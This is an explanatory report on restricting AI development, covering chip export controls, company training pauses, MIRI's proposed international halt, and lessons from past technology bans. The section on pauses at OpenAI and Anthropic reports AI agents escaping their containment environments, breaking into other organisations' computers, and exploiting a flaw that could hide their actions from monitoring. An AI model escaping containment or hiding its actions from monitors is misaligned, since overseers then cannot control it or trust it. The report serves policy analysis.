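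A count from the first day is weak evidence of how the ban will work in a year. But a country without a regulator will struggle to enforce it, and some of the sites operate from outside the Union, which makes them harder to reach than large companies with European customers. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make these companies think harder about safeguards.

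### American controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to slow Chinese development of AI that could have military uses. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, cannot sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, but it can sell two older models to vetted Chinese firms, subject to a 25% tariff. These licensed sales came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the older models, without explaining why or for how long.

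Smugglers also supply China by buying chips supposedly for use in another country and sending them on. In one case, according to an American indictment described in wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, people used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers to hide that the real ones were gone. The size of the trade is very uncertain. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024.

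Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. After the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). This displacement seemed to be legal for years.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets remote access to American AI chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain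 a licence. Most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless they belong to an American company.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. The department now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered these sales.

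It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. The president of the Chinese company Tencent said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", so rented chips evidently mattered to Chinese firms. Yet Chinese companies have trained some of the best models that anyone can download. The Indian Express reports that a recent study found numerical patterns in several of these models that suggest their developers used Blackwell chips. If so, the controls leaked, and the models' success doesn't show what Chinese companies could have done without the chips.

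### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some work later that year, after AI agents in tests or training got out of the environments meant to contain them and in some cases broke into other organisations' computers. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

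| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests run by outsiders, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |

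OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during its summer pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. During the autumn pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

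The companies chose when to stop and restart. Outsiders have had only limited information. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

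OpenAI has also restricted access to the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. In September it shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

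### Calls to slow down or stop

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company committed to a slower pace.

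In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Sanders-Casar bill would put such a ban into American law.

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation that Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. They propose halting dangerous AI development, possibly for decades, which amounts to a moratorium with no fixed end.

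### How the draft agreement would work

The United States and China would lead the coalition and check on each other and everyone else. Their governments would first find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. Officials would also track new chips from the handful of plants that make nearly all of them.

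The agreement would then limit training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much.

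The 16-chip limit supports the compute limits by making secret training slow. Sixteen H100s, each performing a realistic 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24.

Inspectors in the data centres would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones, since people could keep using today's AI systems. The inspectors would need constant physical access at first, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking.

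Governments would also have to restrict research, because better methods can make AI more capable without more computing power. The restrictions would cover research that could make general systems more capable or help people evade the monitoring, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that at most tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research. Officials would interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest secret research.

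Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and the machines that make them. If one of them moved towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt the project. The restrictions would end once researchers had a years-long track record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

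### Objections to a halt

A system that tracks chips and interviews scientists gives governments a lot of power. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the present course is far more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence would leave power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Two of them had been less sure six months earlier, when *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rated the risk of a lasting bad regime as "mid" both under a halt and under today's light regulation. These ratings are only their judgement, but they give no reason to choose a halt as a protection against tyranny. Barnett and Scher favour a halt because they think it greatly lowers the risk of losing control of AI.

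A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that most people would barely notice, since they could keep today's chatbots, and that the public is mostly not "clamoring" for the next ones. They would exempt medical AI as long as it had oversight and was not too general. They may underestimate the loss, because general models already help with mathematics and biology, and nobody knows which future treatments would depend on better ones. The draft agreement acknowledges costs to industry and financial markets but doesn't estimate them.

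Rivals might not join a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody made other countries comply, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The plan therefore depends on global enforcement, and a government might still run a secret project in a military data centre that it refused to open to inspectors. Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, replies in *The Closing Window* that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He admits that world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today.

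The plan's biggest political problem is disagreement about the danger. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is unacceptable, and most safety regulators would agree. But in Jones's economic model, people could accept a one-off risk above 10% if AI also halved the death rate. A person who expects huge benefits and thinks the risk is 1% has little reason to support a halt.

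### Why a fixed limit loses force

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, which would be a 27-fold fall over three years. The table applies this rate to a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start, and to somebody training in secret on 16 chips at the speed assumed above.

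| Years later | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |

The legal limit would also weaken. Training a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal at first but would fall within the limit after about 15 months.

Governments could lower the limits as methods improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which also proposes an international agency, would let the agency do this. But to keep the same protection after three years, governments would also have to cut the 16-chip limit 27-fold, to less than one H100. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is their main reason for restricting research.

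The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Published estimates collected in *The Closing Window* range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After one year of improvement at the 60-fold rate, the 16 chips would need only a month. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. But researchers test many new methods on large clusters, so a limit on training might slow the improvements.

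### Models that anyone can download

Limits on training don't affect models that already exist. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or change it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and, as with encryption software, nobody can recall the copies.

Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. A dangerous open-weight model would therefore probably work on a cluster too small to be monitored under the draft agreement. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards.

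Open-weight models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. In late September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability with 58 points, while the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had 46.3, according to Xiaomi. The gap in points doesn't translate directly into months, but in October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. That estimate may be out of date. If the lag is still short, a government that waits until a closed model proves dangerous may have only months to act before anyone can download a similar one.

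### How governments could lose the option to stop

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett identifies 15 developments that would make this harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without human help |
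| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked new chips; training spread across many small clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

Even keeping a dangerous model private would not fully solve the problem, because training normally leaves many copies on different chips, and nobody can reliably prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore thinks governments must act before anyone trains such a model.

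He can't say when it would be too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell what a model will be able to do until it is trained. He concludes that governments should prepare early. A weakness in this reasoning is that a warning with no date can justify acting at any time. But the measures he recommends now are much milder than a halt. They include tracking chips, keeping chipmaking in a few countries, developing ways to monitor data centres, requiring companies to report what their systems can do, and talking to China.

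He also wants governments to discourage sales of chips to small buyers and promote renting from large data centres, where inspectors could find the chips later. The American rule of November 2026 may work partly against this, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia have more reason to buy smuggled ones, which are much harder to find. The rule does make data centres check who their customers are, which would help with any later monitoring.

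## What made bans hold, and how AI compares

Nobody knows how long a halt to AI development would last, but people have tried to measure how long earlier bans lasted. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, looked for every large-scale ban that a nation, religious group or whole culture had imposed on a technology in the past 1,000 years. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, he reports finding about 40. Ming China forbade large exploration ships for three centuries, but later bans ended much sooner. Kelly thinks a technology banned in one country will thrive in another, so prohibitions are "in effect postponements".

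### Counting only the bans that ended

Kelly's main evidence is a chart that plots how long each ban lasted against the year it began. He left out every ban that was still in force, which makes bans look shorter than they are.

Suppose governments imposed five bans in 1970. Two ended, after 5 and 10 years, and the other three are still in force in 2026, after 56 years. Kelly's chart would show only the two that ended, which lasted 7.5 years on average. The average for all five is already 36.6 years, and it will keep rising while the other three last.

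Leaving out bans that are still in force also makes recent bans look especially short. By 2026, a ban from 1500 could have lasted up to 526 years, but a ban from 2000 that has already ended can't have lasted more than 26. The chart would therefore tend to slope downwards even if bans were lasting as long as ever. A fairer method is to measure the share of bans still in force at each anniversary. In the example, 60% lasted more than ten years, and none of those has ended since.

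Kelly's estimates of how long bans lasted also depend on judgement. He says Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century, while Maas, in his essay for Verfassungsblog, says 250 years. Many of the older bans protected existing trades, as when France banned machine-made cotton cloth, so they may be weak evidence about bans on dangerous technologies.

Kelly is right that a national ban often moves a technology elsewhere, as happened with encryption and three-person IVF. He also accepts that a delay can be useful if a better replacement arrives in the meantime. This happened with CFCs, but "postponement" describes the result poorly, because hardly anyone now wants to use them in refrigerators again.

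### Technologies nobody built

Maas looked for cases of restraint rather than bans, and found many. The United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the planning stage. Maas thinks there were more such cases than he found, because people forget technologies that were never built. He concludes that states have held back more often than people at the time expected, and more often than one would expect from the states' interests.

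But abandoning a technology is evidence of restraint only if somebody had good reason to want it, and many of these projects were useless or too expensive. Teller's giant bomb would have had no sensible target. Nuclear-powered aircraft were costly and risky, and missiles could do the same job. Maas acknowledges that some projects ended because officials thought they wouldn't work, and others because of political infighting.

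AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, under which a case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The only investigated cases on the project's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, are Heninger's three: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials. The list also includes "plausible" cases that nobody on the project has checked, such as CFCs, human genetic engineering and airships.

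This definition excludes most of the useless technologies, but the project looks only for temptations that people resisted. Without a matching list of temptations that people gave in to, it can't show how often people resist.

The geoengineering case shows how a small research community can hold back a field. For decades, climate scientists treated the subject as taboo. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts.

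### The seven cases side by side

The table rates the seven cases on features that might explain why some restrictions held. "Legitimate use left" is how much lawful activity the restriction still allowed.

| Case | Chokepoint | Ease of detection | Producers | Substitutes | Gain from cheating | Agreement on harm | Legitimate use left | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser for bombs | Weak | Low | Many | Varied by place | High for bombers | High | Varied by place | Partly |
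| Nuclear materials | Strong | Fairly high | Few | For some uses | High | High | Most | Mostly |
| Gain-of-function research | Weak | Low | Some | Few | Modest | Low | Varied by rule | For short pauses |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Weak | Mixed | Many | Other weapons | Usually modest | High | Nearly all | Mostly |
| CFCs | Moderate | High, but slow | Few | Yes, in time | Modest | High by 1990 | Essential uses | Yes |
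| Human cloning and heritable editing | Clinics | Low | Many could | Usually | Small | Fairly high | Most | So far |
| Encryption exports | None | Low | Many | None | High | Low | Use at home | No |

The restrictions that held best were mostly ones that few people had much reason to break. A foam maker saved a little money by using illegal CFC-11, and hardly anyone needs a clone. Most people could also carry on as before, either because the rule didn't affect them or because a substitute became available.

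Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a state can gain a great deal from having them. The need for scarce material and large plants helped limit their spread, as a lack of temptation helped other bans hold. Restrictions on encryption had neither advantage, because buyers wanted it and anyone could copy it.

Agreement on the harm helped governments make rules together, but it did not stop people who wanted to cause that harm. Bombers, for example, built fertiliser bombs because of the terrible harm that everyone agreed they caused.

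Seven cases can't establish which of these features matter. They are famous cases that people cite to support an argument, and anyone who rates them already knows how they turned out. With so many features and so few cases, some features could also match the outcomes by luck. Suppose each restriction either held or failed, and seven features unrelated to the outcome each had an independent 50% chance of matching it in each case. The chance that a given feature matched in at least six of the seven cases would be 8/128, or about 6%. The chance that at least one of the seven features did so would be 1 − (120/128)^7, or about 36%.

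In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) looked at attempts to restrict weapons from the crossbow to cluster bombs. They concluded that a weapon's military value matters most, because states are reluctant to give up anything that offers a decisive advantage, but they think some useful weapons can still be controlled. An agreement has a better chance if it draws a simple line, such as "no gas", if states can check on one another, and if only a few states have to agree.

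States must also be able to obey the rule in practice. In the early twentieth century, they agreed to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning became an easy target, and the restraint did not last. Scharre and Lamberth also drew their criteria from history, so they too could have mistaken luck for a pattern, but they studied many more cases.

### Training, running and using AI

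Training a new AI model, running an existing one and using AI for a particular purpose are very different activities, so each needs its own comparison with past bans.

| Feature | Training the most advanced models | Running existing models | Particular uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Strong: thousands of specialised chips | Weak: a few chips are enough | Weak, apart from app stores and large platforms |
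| Ease of detection | High for the site, lower for what it is doing | Low | High for public services, low for private use |
| Producers | A few companies | Anyone with the hardware | Many |
| Substitutes | Existing and specialised models | Few | Often |
| Gain from cheating | Possibly enormous | Often high | Usually modest |
| Agreement on harm | Low | Low | High for some uses |
| Legitimate use left by a ban | Most present uses | Little | Nearly all |

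**Training** is most like the nuclear case. Only a few plants make advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. *The Closing Window* points out that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so this chokepoint probably won't disappear suddenly.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find, since they show up in satellite images and use a great deal of electricity, but it is harder to find out what they are computing. A half-built reactor is obviously a reactor, but as AI Impacts notes, a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Barnett suggests that if governments didn't trust any method of monitoring the chips, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. That would be convincing, but people would also lose the use of existing AI.

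Developers might also get around the chokepoint by spreading one training run across many small sites. Internet providers could look for the unusual traffic this would create, though Barnett thinks a skilled group might hide it.

**Running** a model is more like encryption. Anyone with a copy and a few suitable chips can do it, and a ban would take away tools that people use every day. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) adds a third activity, post-training, which means training a finished model further to change it. Post-training an open-weight model can take very little computing power, so it is about as hard to control as running one.

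The boundary between training a model and running it is becoming less clear. Some models give better answers when they run for longer, so a developer can make them more capable without retraining them. AI companies are also trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, running a model could produce better ways to train its successor.

**Particular uses** of AI are the easiest to ban, and bans on them resemble those on cloning and chemical weapons. The European Union's ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent affects almost no other use, and few people will defend what it forbids. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed because it has so many applications. Scharre and Lamberth think the same of a ban on all military AI, but expect that states could agree to restrict some specific military uses.

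### The nuclear analogy

Encouraged by the similarity between chips and uranium, people have proposed nuclear-style controls on AI, such as an international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Hatz lists the usual objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons have a single use. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes quickly and unpredictably, and no event has persuaded the world of its dangers the way Hiroshima persuaded it of the bomb's.

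Even chips and uranium differ in important ways. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and nuclear technology has nothing like a trained model that anyone can copy. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, whereas the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling.

Hatz still finds the comparison useful, even if AI is not much like a nuclear weapon, because nuclear history offers both ideas to adapt, such as deterrence, and mistakes to avoid. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction so that each great power could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. The Baruch Plan is an example of a mistake, because it offered rivals terms that looked designed to preserve one country's lead. Governments also once seriously discussed handing a powerful technology to an international body, which makes similar ideas for AI harder to dismiss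 as absurd.

These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't show that a nuclear-style treaty would work for AI. Hatz also reviewed only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so writers who thought the comparison was pointless were unlikely to be included.

The comparison with nuclear arms control matters most for verification, because there are few other precedents. Nuclear arms control has produced more than a dozen international agreements with verification requirements, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker counts only two other major ones since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that states have since abandoned. Hatz reports that Baker is cautiously optimistic that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear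 one, if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds a less encouraging parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention. It attributes the convention's lack of inspections to the mix of governments and private companies involved, the global spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. All three apply to AI, but they are a bigger problem for controls on running models than for controls on training the largest ones, which few organisations can afford to do.

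### The case that AI can be restricted

The case for optimism is strongest for restrictions on training the most advanced models under present conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on the concentrated supply of AI chips to make verification possible, and on the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, to lead. This fits Scharre and Lamberth's finding that agreements are easier when few states are needed. People could also keep using today's models, so they would avoid sudden losses like those Afghan and Sri Lankan farmers suffered.

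A government would be tempted to violate a ban on superintelligence if it expected to gain an enormous advantage. A state that secretly builds a nuclear weapon gets something it can control, but a government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own people, would see nothing to gain by building it first. If the major powers came to believe this, they would be less tempted to cheat.

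Some of the people building AI take the danger seriously. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei as putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Yet his company, Anthropic, continues to build more capable models, so believing in a substantial risk is evidently not enough to make a developer stop. A developer may accept the risk in the hope of large benefits, or because they expect a less careful rival to go ahead anyway.

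### The case that it cannot

Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint in general, but he has doubts about restraining AI. He noticed that technologies that states gave up on their own had often needed many years of work, with an uncertain reward and nothing useful to sell along the way. In other cases, a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. Several AI companies compete, and they can sell each new model while they work on the next. Maas also thinks AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible.

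He wrote this in August 2022, two months before the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Governments have since learned more about using chips as a chokepoint, and public opposition to superintelligence has become more visible. His point about profits is stronger now because AI companies earn far more.

A second problem is that even successful restrictions don't stop everyone. Nine states have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty it had sponsored, factories in China made illegal CFC-11, and He Jiankui edited embryos. The world could withstand these failures. AI Impacts points out that most technological risks grow with the amount people build. Two nuclear plants, for example, produce about twice as much waste as one. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a restriction as effective as the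 one on nuclear power would not be enough.

A treaty could still work without full compliance if inspectors caught violators before they finished training. That is plausible while training takes large sites and months of work, but it becomes less plausible as methods improve and need less of both. A limit on training could therefore succeed for some years and then fail.

Governments also agree much less about the danger of AI than they did about CFCs by 1990. A serious accident might change that, but it might not lead to sensible rules. AI Impacts thinks Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. An AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on the system involved, while companies kept training more dangerous ones.
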